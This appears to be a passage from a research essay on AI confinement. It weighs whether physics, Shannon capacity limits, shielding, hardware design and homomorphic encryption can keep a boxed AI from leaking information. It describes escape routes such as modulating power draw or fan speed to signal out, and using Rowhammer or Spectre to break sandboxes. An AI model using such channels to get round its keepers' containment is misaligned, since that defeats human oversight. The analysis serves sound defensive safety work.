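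The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, in which each kind of particle is a vibration of a field that fills all of space, as the photon is of the electromagnetic field. The Core Theory is also an effective theory, which describes events below some chosen energy, the cutoff, without describing what happens above it. Undiscovered heavy particles or an unknown fine structure of space can affect low-energy events only by shifting the strengths of the known interactions, which experimenters have already measured, or by adding small corrections. Those corrections shrink as the energy of an event falls further below the cutoff.

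Carroll puts the cutoff at 10^11 electronvolts, the energy up to which accelerators have thoroughly explored individual collisions. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Chemical bonds involve a few electronvolts, and the fusion reactions he cites involve about 10^7. Transistors in a processor run at roughly one volt, so their electrons carry about one electronvolt, a hundred billion times less than the cutoff. A correction that shrinks in proportion to the energy would be about one part in a hundred billion at that energy, and many corrections shrink faster.

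He argues that the laws beneath everyday life have the form of an effective quantum field theory, and that the Core Theory is one that agrees with all the data at everyday energies. Changing it would mean either altering how the known fields behave or adding new ones. Altering the known fields enough to matter would grossly violate the pattern of shrinking corrections, and experiments directly limit such changes. New fields would have to be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to make a difference. He concludes that we have good reason, though not proof, to think the laws are complete at these energies.

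An effective field theory comes with its own limit, stated as an energy, so physicists can be fairly confident about untested cases below that limit. Newton's law of gravity also passed every test until it failed, but Carroll argues that nothing in the law indicated where it would fail. It might have broken down at high speeds, for very weak forces, or for antimatter.

At everyday temperatures, most kinds of particle decay almost at once. The ones left are protons, neutrons, electrons, photons, neutrinos and gravitons, the predicted quanta of gravity. Anything that crosses a wall has to use these as carriers.

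| Carrier | What moves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, light, and electric and magnetic fields | The electromagnetic field | Conducting enclosures, opaque walls, distance |
| Electric current | Electrons in a conductor | Having no conductor through the wall |
| Sound, vibration and conducted heat | Atoms pushing on their neighbors | Vacuum, soft mounts, insulation |
| Air, dust, objects and people | Atoms in bulk | Seals, locks and searches |
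| Nuclear radiation | Neutrons, electrons, nuclei, photons | Thick or dense material |
| Gravity | The gravitational field | Nothing blocks it, but it is extremely weak |
| Neutrinos | Neutrinos | Nothing blocks them, but they almost never interact |

Every physical effect that anyone identified in the Sussex circuits belongs in the first two rows. The evolved radio used electromagnetic waves, and the NOT gate used current through an oscilloscope.

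A computer can do almost nothing with the last two rows, gravity and neutrinos, even though walls stop neither. If it moved a 10-gram part back and forth a meter from an instrument, the part's pull on the instrument would be about 15 trillion times weaker than the Earth's. Neutrinos rarely interact with matter. About 10 trillion pass through every square centimeter near the Earth each second, but Carroll estimates that only about one interacts with a person's body in a lifetime. A program also has no means of producing them on demand.

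Heat is harder for the builders to contain. Almost all the electrical power that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so they can delay and smooth its release but cannot prevent it.

### Knowing the laws without knowing what they do

The main objection is that people can know every law of physics and still not know what a complicated machine will do. Carroll agrees, saying it would be ludicrous to claim that we understand the higher levels, since a theory of atoms is little help with psychology or economics. In Discover's *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, a popular version of the argument, he claims only that we understand the underlying principles, not how everything plays out.

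*Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) holds that large systems seem to follow laws of their own only because no computer will ever be big enough to track their parts. To predict a game of snooker, people replace something like 10^23 atomic quantities with 22 balls and two cues. This works because most of the fine detail has little effect at large scales, which is also why people can build a bridge without having studied the forces inside the proton.

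Physicists can ignore what lies far above the energy cutoff because its effects shrink in a known way. The builders of a box also rely on a simplified description, the digital abstraction, but that justification doesn't apply to it. Stray charge and tiny delays involve the same energies as the signals themselves, and they stay harmless only in circuits that engineers have built to keep them so. Thompson's chip and the Castle Bravo bomb both obeyed the Core Theory, and both did things that their builders had not predicted.

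A builder can answer that a wall can block a signal even if nobody knows how the signal arose. A metal enclosure weakens radio waves whether they come from a transmitter, a loose wire or a combination of transistors that no engineer has thought of. The builder needs a complete list of carriers and a figure for how well the wall stops each one, and Carroll's argument supplies the list. This answer seems right to me as far as the carriers go, but the difficulty then shifts to the wall, which is also a physical object with effects of its own.

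If Carroll is right, anything we don't yet know about a computer in a room follows from laws already in the textbooks, whereas in the 11th century the laws behind an air conditioner were still unknown. A proponent of the unforeseen-channels argument can reply that known laws still leave room for a lot of new technology. By Carroll's own account, the last new particle or force that technology put to use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Everything engineers have built since, including quantum computers, came from more sophisticated ways of using particles and forces they already knew about.

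### How many bits can get through

Even a carrier that gets past the wall delivers only so much information. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, gave the limit for a signal mixed with random noise:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the channel capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which information can be sent reliably. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the channel carries. S is the average signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same frequency range. If the signal has three times the power of the noise and the band is 1,000 Hz wide, then log2(1 + 3) = 2 and the capacity is 2,000 bits per second.

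Shannon derived the limit from geometry. A signal that lasts t seconds in a band of width B takes 2Bt numbers to specify, so it can be treated as a point in 2Bt dimensions. Noise shifts the point in a random direction. When there are many dimensions, the shifted point almost always lands near the surface of a ball around the original, with a radius proportional to √N. All the received signals fit inside a bigger ball, with a radius proportional to √(S + N). A receiver can tell two signals apart only if their small balls don't overlap, so the number of usable signals is at most the ratio of the volumes, ((S + N)/N)^(Bt). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives the formula.

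This derivation doesn't depend on who chose the signals. Shannon proved that sufficiently complicated codes can come as close to the limit as anyone likes, and that no code can beat it while keeping errors arbitrarily rare. Quantum methods can't get around it either, at least in the standard models of a noisy optical link. *Classical Capacity of Single-Mode Bosonic Gaussian Channels* (2026) contains a proof that entangling successive signals cannot raise the capacity of these channels. If the number of photons is strictly capped, the chance of correctly decoding a message sent at a rate above capacity falls exponentially as the message gets longer.

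A sender could try to gain by spreading the signal over a wider band. But warm objects produce noise at every frequency, and its power is N = kTB, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A wider band therefore lets in more noise. Capacity climbs quickly until the noise equals the signal, and after that it can grow by only another 44%. It levels off at

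S/(kT ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Suppose a computer gives off a stray emission of 1 milliwatt, or 10^−3 watts. Shielding of 100 dB cuts this by a factor of ten billion, to 10^−13 watts, and a further 40 dB lost on the way to the receiver leaves 10^−17 watts. At room temperature (290 kelvin), kT ln 2 is about 2.8 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing the received power by this gives a maximum data rate of about 3,600 bits per second. A 1,000 Hz band would allow half that rate, and a 10,000 Hz band nearly 90%. The table extends the example to greater total losses, taking a page of text as 16,000 bits.

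| Total loss | Power received | Ceiling | Time to send a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 dB | 10^−17 W | 3,600 bits per second | 4 seconds |
| 160 dB | 10^−19 W | 36 bits per second | 7 minutes |
| 180 dB | 10^−21 W | One bit every 3 seconds | 12 hours |
| 200 dB | 10^−23 W | One bit every 5 minutes | 51 days |
| 240 dB | 10^−27 W | About one bit a month | 1,400 years |

The table supports the case for confinement, because intelligence helps so little against shielding. Shannon found that the simple pulse codes of his day needed about 8 dB more power than an ideal code, or about six times as much, over most of the practical range. Another 10 dB of shielding would therefore cancel any gain a superintelligence could get by improving on those codes.

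The optimizer might instead find a way to emit more than a milliwatt. Whatever the mechanism, conservation of energy prevents a machine that draws 300 watts from steadily emitting more than 300 watts. With 240 dB of loss, even 300 watts would allow at most about one bit every nine seconds.

The first row is less reassuring, because shielding that lets through one part in ten billion of the power still leaves room, in principle, for about 39 megabytes a day. Keepers who want the ceiling near zero need much stronger shielding at every frequency the machine could use. Whether they achieve that depends on how the shielding is built and checked.

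The ceiling also depends on several assumptions. The T in the formula is the temperature of the noise, so a receiver cooled to 4 kelvin, in surroundings just as cold, would have a ceiling about 70 times higher. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* adds a quantum term, negligible at a few thousand bits per second, to the energy needed for each bit, and notes that the formula is an upper bound only if the noise is thermal. Heat conducted through a wall needs a separate calculation, because 100 dB of radio shielding does not reduce it. Bandwidth is the main constraint on that channel. If only changes slower than 0.01 Hz get through, a signal a million times stronger than the noise can carry just 0.2 bits per second. The formula places no useful limit on data carried out on a memory card, because that is not a signal sent through noise.

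### A receiver that knows what to listen for

All these figures are for a receiver built for the signal. In Shannon's model of communication, the receiver roughly reverses what the transmitter did. In his proof, it compares what arrives with every signal the transmitter might have sent and picks the nearest, so it must have the complete list of possible signals beforehand.

A device that happens to be nearby has no such list. A Wi-Fi receiver listening to a band 20 million hertz wide picks up 8 × 10^−14 watts of thermal noise, about 8,000 times the signal in the first row of the table. Shannon pointed out that two signals that differ only slightly can still be told apart if the difference lasts long enough. But the receiver must identify the right differences and add them up over time, and a Wi-Fi receiver instead treats everything as noise. Laboratory demonstrations of signalling by stray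 emissions generally rely on a receiver prepared for the purpose.

Devices that were not set up to receive a message still respond to much cruder signals. A strong enough disturbance will interfere with a radio, and enough heat will switch on a fan. These effects need no code, but they convey little beyond the fact that something happened. A strong signal in a standard format would convey more. The physical limit then matters less than the threshold at which the device starts to respond, which is usually much higher.

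People can also act as receivers, and unlike a router they can get better at it. A technician who notices a strange regularity in a meter reading might record it, show it to colleagues and try to decode it, as the scientists did with the flickering stars in Yudkowsky's story. A second copy of the system, running outside, might guess which code the confined one would choose without prior agreement, though it would still need a suitable instrument and some reason to look. Both cases are consistent with Shannon's work, but speculative.

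Low capacity does not always mean little harm, either. A fire alarm conveys about one bit, but it empties a building because everyone inside already knows what to do. One bit a month could matter if something outside were already prepared to act on it. Without that preparation, the system would have to explain what it wanted in full, and sending a single page at one bit a month would take about 1,400 years.

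### The speed of light and Landauer's limit

The speed of light is another physical limit that often comes up in this debate, but it does little to confine a machine. No influence can travel faster than light, and light crosses a room far too quickly for the machine's keepers to react. The limit would matter for a plan that needed quick replies from another planet.

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit of information, kT ln 2. The same quantity appears in the wide-band ceiling, although that ceiling concerns energy that reaches a receiver. At 290 kelvin, the limit would still allow a machine giving off 300 watts to erase about 10^23 bits per second. Ordinary logic gates give off far more heat than the limit requires (Whitelam 2026, *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*), so real machines come nowhere near this rate.

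Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and physicists disagree about whether sending it must also use energy. An older view holds that in principle it need not, if the sender is slow and careful enough. Yadav and Wolpert (2024), in *Minimal thermodynamic cost of communication*, derived a general relation between the rate of transmission and the least entropy, or disorder, it can produce. The Santa Fe Institute's *For computational devices, talk isn't cheap* presents their result as a challenge to the older view. For a channel used only once, *Dynamical Landauer principle* equates sending n bits with transmitting n times kT ln 2 of energy.

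The outcome matters little for confinement, because even if each bit required the full kT ln 2 of energy, a millionth of a watt would be enough to send about 360 trillion bits per second.

### What undiscovered physics would have to be like

A carrier missing from the list would have to interact with ordinary matter strongly enough for a computer to produce it and for something outside to respond, yet have gone undetected in every experiment so far. Carroll explains why these requirements conflict. Under crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, any new particle that can bounce off an electron can also appear when an electron and its antiparticle annihilate. Accelerators can therefore make such particles, and physicists can notice them even when they leave the detector.

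One such test used the Z boson, a heavy particle that decays into lighter ones. A new light particle would give it another way to decay and shorten its life. Measurements at CERN put the number of neutrino-like particles at 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008, which rules out any beyond the three known neutrinos. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10^10 electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter even as strongly as neutrinos, which barely interact at all. Heavier particles could exist around us, but astronomers' measurements of dark matter limit their number. At 10^11 electronvolts each, there could be at most about three per liter.

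A new force might instead be too weak to detect in single particles but add up over a large object, as gravity does. Experimenters look for such a force by measuring the pull between objects of different composition. Any new force that reaches beyond a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity, and beyond a millimeter it must be less than a thousandth as strong. At a micrometer, the limits allow a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but electromagnetism is about 10^27 times stronger still.

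These conclusions rest on quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, the principle that distant events do not affect each other directly. Several philosophers doubt that this framework is as secure as Carroll thinks. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports Laura Ruetsche's objection that the deeper theory may not be a quantum field theory, so arguments about how such theories behave at low energy may not apply to it. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions why we believe that large things depend entirely on small ones. That belief grew out of everyday experience, which does not extend to anything near the smallest scales physicists theorize about.

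Both objections weaken the claim of completeness, but neither identifies a new carrier. The measurements of forces between objects also remain valid whatever the deeper theory turns out to be. In Edge's *We Know All The Particles And Forces That We're Made Of*, Carroll accepts that he could be wrong and says a violation of quantum field theory in the everyday world would be among the most surprising discoveries in the history of science.

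The loophole in Carroll's paper most relevant to a confined computer is a failure of locality. In the Core Theory, the force an object exerts is the sum of the forces from its particles, so physicists can learn from a lump of metal what the same particles would do in any other shape. Carroll imagines a force that depends on how the particles are arranged, so that a human brain would produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. A force that only certain computations produced would be of this type, and experiments on plain lumps of matter would not detect it. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully, and he sees little reason to. A confined system would also have to discover the force from inside the box, with fewer instruments than the physicists who have never seen a sign of it.

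Yudkowsky's own scenario for catastrophe does not require new physics. In *AGI Ruin* he relies on what he calls "physically attainable lower bounds", meaning technology that known physics already appears to allow, and his scenario begins with the system getting access to the internet.

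## How much can hardware design, shielding and testing rule out?

Physical law limits how much can get through a wall of a given strength, but people still have to build the wall and the computer behind it. Engineers cannot list every stray effect in a chip or a room, so they rely on circuits that remove small errors before they add up and on barriers that weaken a whole class of signal carriers at once.

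### Circuits that remove their own errors

Thompson wrote that designing a circuit like the tone discriminator on paper would require equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody can work that way, so engineers restrict what a circuit may do until they can reason about it. They split it into parts small enough to understand, limit how the parts can affect one another, and treat each group of parts as a single part of something larger. Thompson deliberately left out these restrictions. His circuits had no modules, no limit on feeding outputs back into inputs, no clock, and no handshaking, in which parts exchange signals to confirm that data is ready.

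The restrictions that make design manageable also suppress effects nobody has thought of. Suppose a chip uses 0 volts for 0 and 1 volt for 1, and that near either value a gate passes on only a tenth of any error in its input. If a stray field pushes one input up by 0.1 volts, the gate's output is off by 0.01 volts, and after five gates the error is a millionth of a volt. An analog amplifier would pass the disturbance along or enlarge it, which is how the evolved radio could work with such a faint signal.

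The clock removes timing errors because the chip stores only the values present at each tick, after the voltages have settled. Thompson's circuit depended on exact delays along particular wires, and a clocked chip discards that information.

Random noise will occasionally push a voltage across the line between 0 and 1, so designers leave a margin. Noise exceeds five times its typical size, in a given direction, about once in 3.5 million tries. A chip with a billion gates and a billion ticks a second makes 10^18 tries every second, so it needs a much larger margin than five. With a margin of ten times the typical noise, it would make an error about every day and a half, and with a margin of twelve, about every 18 million years.

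This arithmetic explains why computers are so reliable, but it applies only to random noise, where disturbances are independent, and not to a disturbance that a program can repeat until the effects add up. The digital abstraction also covers only the values of the bits, not the time each operation takes or the current it draws.

### Barriers against whole classes of carrier

A radio wave entering a metal sheet drives currents that weaken it by the same proportion over each equal depth of metal. It loses about 8.7 dB over each skin depth, which for copper is about 0.065 mm at 1 MHz, so a copper sheet 1 mm thick absorbs more than 130 dB at that frequency. At 1 kHz the skin depth is about 2 mm, and the same sheet absorbs only about 4 dB. Reflection at the surface adds to both figures, though it does little against slowly changing magnetic fields.

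Official requirements are also weaker at low frequencies. The US National Security Agency's specification NSA 94-106 requires shielded enclosures to attenuate radio waves up to 10 GHz by 100 dB, but magnetic fields at 1 kHz by only about 20 dB. MIL-STD-188-125, the US military standard for protecting fixed sites against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, requires 80 dB between 10 MHz and 1 GHz but only 20 dB at 10 kHz.

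Distance makes up for much of this weakness. The magnetic field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so moving a receiver from 10 centimeters away to 10 meters away weakens the field a millionfold, or 120 dB. Keepers who control the surrounding space can also remove the receivers. A ban on phones and radios within 50 meters works against all radio signals, including ones nobody has measured. It doesn't cover the keepers' own instruments, which also have to be counted as possible receivers, as the case of Layzell's oscilloscope shows.

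In practice most of the leakage comes through the openings. Builders line doors with springy metal contacts and cover air vents with metal honeycomb, whose cells are too narrow for radio waves to travel down. They can also replace copper data cables with glass fiber, which carries no current. Power is harder to deal with. A filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz mains supply through and blocks radio frequencies, but a computer can vary the current it draws by alternating between working and idling, slowly enough for the changes to pass the filter. If the line passed only changes slower than once a second, and the variation were a million times stronger than the noise, the line could still carry up to about 20 bits per second by Shannon's formula. Keepers could run the machine from batteries inside the room, or add a load that holds the total current steady.

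Inspectors test a shielded room by putting a transmitter on one side of the wall and an antenna on the other. The result applies to any signal at the tested frequency, because the metal weakens it by the same ratio whatever its strength or pattern. The inspectors have to test every frequency the machine could use and repeat the tests as the door contacts wear.

The US Defense Department's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, gave figures for how much leakage to accept through covert channels. These let one program on a shared machine signal to another by a route the machine's designers never meant for communication. The department considered more than 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and it wanted systems to be able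 to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds. It accepted that removing every slow channel would hurt performance too much.

A 1-milliwatt emission that loses 140 dB on the way out can carry at most 3,600 bits per second. Meeting the 1985 threshold of one bit per second would take another 36 dB of loss, which a second enclosure around the first could supply. That rate may still be too high, since a 256-bit encryption key would get out in a little over four minutes.

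### Rowhammer

Two flaws in ordinary computers show the limits of the digital abstraction. The first is in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit in a cell as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and to read one, the memory opens its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row.

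*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly opening and closing one row of memory makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. A program can therefore corrupt data it has no permission to access just by reading its own, an effect researchers call Rowhammer.

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Opening a row as few as 139,000 times was enough to flip a bit. At about 50 nanoseconds per opening, that takes about 7 milliseconds, roughly a ninth of the time between refreshes.

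DRAM manufacturers had known that memory cells can disturb one another since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. They improved the isolation between cells and screened finished chips for disturbance errors, but faulty chips still passed. They missed or underestimated how far the disturbance could build up when an ordinary program repeatedly opened the same rows.

A reasonable test could miss the flaw. In one control experiment, a program that read a single address millions of times caused no errors, because the row stayed open throughout and only repeated opening does the damage. The number of errors also depended heavily on access speed. With the same module, an Intel processor making 12.3 million memory accesses a second caused about 22,900 errors, while an AMD processor making 6.1 million caused 59, so a tester with the slower machine could easily have mistaken a serious flaw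 for a minor one.

Rowhammer was discovered fairly quickly. According to *RowHammer* (2016), the earliest affected module in a study published in 2014 dated from 2010. Intel was filing patent applications about the problem by 2012.

Fixing Rowhammer has taken much longer. Kim and colleagues proposed that each time a row opens, the memory should refresh its neighbors with some small probability. This would work without identifying the weak cells or the program responsible. If the probability were one in a thousand, the chance of 139,000 openings without a single refresh would be 0.999^139,000, or about 10^−60. But that chance depends on how many openings it takes to cause an error. If a denser chip failed after 10,000, about one attempt in 22,000 would avoid a refresh, and a program can make many attempts.

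Manufacturers mostly adopted a different defense, which tracks how often a few rows are opened and refreshes the neighbors of the ones opened most often. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes a series of attacks that got past it, including one that used more rows than it could track. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Phoenix* that the version in DDR5, the current generation of memory, had considerably fewer blind spots than older versions, but they still got past it. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and could give an attacker full control of a computer in less than two minutes.

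Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair flipped ones, has also proved less reliable than people hoped. Amir (2026) writes in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that Nvidia recommended it for a year as the answer to Rowhammer on graphics processors, until an attack called GPUThor cast doubt on that advice for workstation cards. Google points out that engineers did not design these correction schemes for security.

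A more thorough repair is to count how many times each memory row is opened and refresh its neighbors before enough openings accumulate to flip their bits, as *PVAC* (2026) explains. The latest DDR5 standard includes counters for every row, but Google reported that current DDR5 systems did not support them and that the feature would come in later versions.

The counters should work even though the physics is still partly unexplained. Mutlu (2026) writes in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* that the mechanisms physicists have proposed do not account for all the major observations, and presents simulations meant to close the gap. Thompson and Layzell similarly could not fully explain the timekeeper in their circuit. But engineers can close a channel they don't fully understand if they can measure some quantity, in this case the number of openings, and keep it below the level at which anything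 happens.

### Spectre

Rowhammer changes stored bits. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, leaves every bit correct and leaks information through timing.

A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data that determines which path to take. Fetching that data from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor predicts the likely path and starts executing it instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the branch.

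*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the work a processor discards after a wrong prediction leaves traces. That work may have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the processor does not undo this. Reading the same data again is then measurably faster. A program that causes the right kind of wrong prediction and times these reads can work out the contents of memory it should not be able to read.

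*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) explains that the designers' model left out the processor's internal state. Programmers think of a processor as a machine that has memory and carries out one instruction after another. The real processor imitates this machine but also has caches, predictors and other internal parts that programmers are not supposed to see. Designers count it as correct if its visible results match those of the simple machine, but many internal states correspond to each visible one. Two runs of a program can therefore end in the same visible state with different data in the cache.

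The difference would be harmless if programs could not measure it, but most computers give them a clock. Making the clock less precise does not solve the problem, because a program can amplify a tiny timing difference until even a coarse clock shows it. Mcilroy and colleagues built a mathematical model to show that such leaks can arise whenever a machine takes shortcuts that depend on its hidden state and lets programs measure time, so they are not bugs in particular chips.

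Specialists already understood most of the parts of Spectre. Researchers demonstrated practical timing attacks on encryption in 1996, and later attacks used caches. But those attacks observed work that a program was supposed to do, so engineers could protect the few programs that handled secrets. Spectre leaks information from work that should never have happened, which exposes everything in the victim program's memory. Chip designers had assumed that such work, once discarded, had no consequences for security. Mcilroy and colleagues write that top minds overlooked the flaw for decades and that it affected billions of processors.

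Spectre is therefore the best evidence so far for the premise that keepers may fail to recognize a channel. The cache and the clock were well known, but nobody had drawn the right conclusion from them. Yet Kocher's team and a group at Google independently found overlapping results, which suggests that the flaw went unnoticed because few people had looked for it rather than because it was beyond human understanding.

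Chip and software makers responded with patches and design changes. Google's browser team first tried to stop untrusted code from misusing speculative execution within a program. The team concluded that no known software measure could do this completely, and changed Chrome to keep untrusted code in a separate process from the data it might steal.

Researchers are still finding ways around the defenses. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes one that used a gap, typically tens of nanoseconds on some AMD chips, between the processor clearing its stored predictions and using them. The attack read protected memory at about five bytes (40 bits) per second, 40 times the rate the Defense Department considered acceptable in 1985. AMD's patch mitigates the attack. Intel told the researchers it planned no further measures because real-world use would depend on too many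 conditions.

In August 2026, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reported that all the major variants worked on some processors built to a newer, open design. Existing software defenses do not carry over directly to these chips. A month later, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) described an attack on just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate programs into machine code while they run. These compilers reuse memory addresses, so the processor may briefly apply a prediction it made for old code to new code at the same address. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* says that Linux developers and Oracle have responded with mitigations.

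### A shared machine or a separate one

Both flaws need a victim inside the same computer. Rowhammer affects rows of memory close to the ones a program opens, and Spectre leaves traces in parts of the processor that the attacker and the victim share. Someone who ran an untrusted program in 2010 on its own computer, with no network connection, would have kept it from using either flaw against anyone else's data, years before the flaws were published, because none of that data was on the machine.

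This is the best argument for physical barriers over software ones. A sandbox, a restricted environment inside a shared computer, depends on every component the two sides share, and those components have a great many states that nobody has checked, whereas a separate machine depends on a physical gap. If an AI company tests a dangerous system in a sandbox on ordinary cloud hardware, Rowhammer and Spectre are directly relevant to whether the sandbox can contain the system.

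Hardware flaws such as Rowhammer matter less on a separate machine, but they can still give a program control of its whole computer, including settings that the keepers may have relied on. A keeper who has turned off the wireless card in software should assume that the system can turn it back on. Physically removing the card eliminates that risk. Software controls on fans, power limits and logs are vulnerable in the same way. The outer barrier should hold even if the system controls every component inside it.

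Defenders of confinement can also point out that the people who found these flaws had far better access than a boxed system would. Kim and colleagues used special test boards, a heated chamber and 129 memory modules. Google and its partners had new boards built to study DDR5 because manufacturers keep the details of their defenses secret, and Google says an attacker must understand the particular memory system in depth.

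This is true, but a confined program would have published research to start from. Kim and colleagues also produced errors with an ordinary program that needed no special privileges. A program that can read a clock and check its own memory gets immediate feedback on both kinds of effect.

Ordinary testing is a weak defense against that kind of search because an optimizer does not choose its inputs at random. If engineers run a billion random tests and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a billion, but only for inputs of the same random kind. If exactly one 64-bit number triggers a fault, those tests have about one chance in 18 billion of including it, while a system that has worked out the cause can enter that number directly. The wall test is better because metal weakens all signals of one frequency in the same proportion, whereas a memory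 chip may work correctly for 138,999 openings and fail at the next.

The history of repairs is not very reassuring about a confined system. Defenders patched Rowhammer and Spectre because researchers reported them. MIT's researchers, for example, notified AMD and Intel in February 2026, which let AMD prepare its patch. A system trying to exploit a flaw would have no reason to report it, so its keepers would have to notice the effects themselves. Monitoring the hardware and replacing it regularly therefore matter more than they would for a computer whose flaws are likely to become public.

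### What a tight box costs

One drawback of designing hardware to prevent leaks is lost speed. Mcilroy and colleagues trace timing leaks to optimization itself. A processor could take the same time over every memory access, whether or not the data was in the cache, but it would then lose most of the cache's benefit. According to TechRadar, the first round of Spectre fixes slowed many chips significantly. Companies that sell computing by the hour have good reason to avoid such slowdowns, but keepers who were worried enough about a system could accept a slower machine.

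The greater drawback of confinement is that it limits the system's useful output. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of hardware under a dozen meters of concrete treats safety and usefulness as nearly incompatible. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post from a 2022 research training program, treats the tradeoff as a matter of degree. It accepts that a system might find hidden ways to signal, such as changing the speed of its cooling fan to send Morse code. It then assumes a physical box that blocks such tricks, so the main remaining risk is the channels that researchers open themselves.

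The post proposes that researchers open a channel only when they expect the information to outweigh the risk of manipulation. An automated test that reports a whole-number percentage lets out less than 7 bits, while a researcher who reads one page of the system's writing takes in about 16,000. The post therefore favors narrow automated tests at first, with wider channels only if the system passes. It also suggests that people might safely use even a very intelligent system if it could only answer multiple-choice questions and many experts patiently audited its answers. For a sufficiently capable system, it recommends cutting back on researchers and inspection tools unless they provide a great deal of information relative to the risk.

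The post concedes that bits are a crude measure, since the same number of bits is riskier when reviewers are in a hurry. A more basic difficulty is that a protein made of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes only about 1,300 bits to specify, less than a tenth of a page. If the keepers can't tell from the sequence whether the protein is a medicine or a poison, limiting the system to 1,300 bits does not protect them. A leak at one bit per second would carry the whole design in 22 minutes.

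Keepers can avoid this by using only answers they can check themselves, but they then have to give up designs that no human could evaluate. They give up less on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a very large number.

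## Can encryption or mathematical proof close routes that nobody has listed?

A Faraday cage blocks radio, a channel people already know about. Several researchers have looked for protection that would also work against channels nobody has thought of. They have tried encrypting the confined program so that its hardware has nothing meaningful to leak, proving mathematically that no information gets out, and designing an agent that would gain nothing by escaping.

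### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a computer is working on it. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains that if you encrypt a message with an ordinary cipher, double the result and then decrypt it, you get gibberish instead of the doubled message. Under homomorphic encryption, arithmetic on the encrypted numbers produces an encrypted version of the right answer.

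A toy version uses the secret key 101. It encrypts a bit by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and the bit 0 might become 0 + 4 + 404 = 408. To decrypt, it divides by 101, which leaves an odd remainder for a 1 and an even remainder for a 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 4.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply 714 and 408. The sum, 1,122, leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the key, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the sum of 1 and 0. The product, 291,312, leaves a remainder of 28, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the product of 1 and 0. The person has added and multiplied two bits without knowing what they were. Engineers can build any digital computation from these two operations and fixed bits, so in principle the same method can run any program.

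The remainders grow with each multiplication, and once a remainder passes 101 the answer can be wrong. Multiplying 291,312 by 714 should give another 0, but the remainder of 196 wraps around to 95, which decrypts as 1. According to *A very casual introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2012), the schemes of the 1980s and 1990s usually handled either addition or multiplication, and none could handle both without serious limitations. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010) described a scheme without those limitations. Such schemes periodically refresh the encrypted numbers to shrink the accumulated error, a slow step called bootstrapping. Real keys are also far too large to guess.

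### Why the emissions should carry nothing

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano pointed out that a computer gives off radiation and heat, and that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. To confine a dangerous AI, he proposed encrypting the whole program and running it on a machine that never holds the key.

The machine still warms the room and emits radio waves, but what it emits depends only on encrypted numbers. Suppose running the encrypted AI set off a fire 30% of the time, while running an encrypted harmless program of the same length did so 1% of the time. If each program was equally likely to be running, an observer who guessed the AI after a fire and the harmless program otherwise would be right about 65% of the time instead of 50%. Secure encryption rules this out, because it means that nobody can do noticeably better than chance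 with any feasible amount of computation. Christiano concludes that the AI would have "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world".

The argument doesn't depend on whether the carrier is radio, heat or something else, so it also covers unlisted channels, provided that nothing in the surroundings can break the encryption. It covers Rowhammer and Spectre too. A homomorphic computation follows a sequence of steps fixed in advance, so the encrypted program can't choose which memory rows to open or which branches the processor will mispredict.

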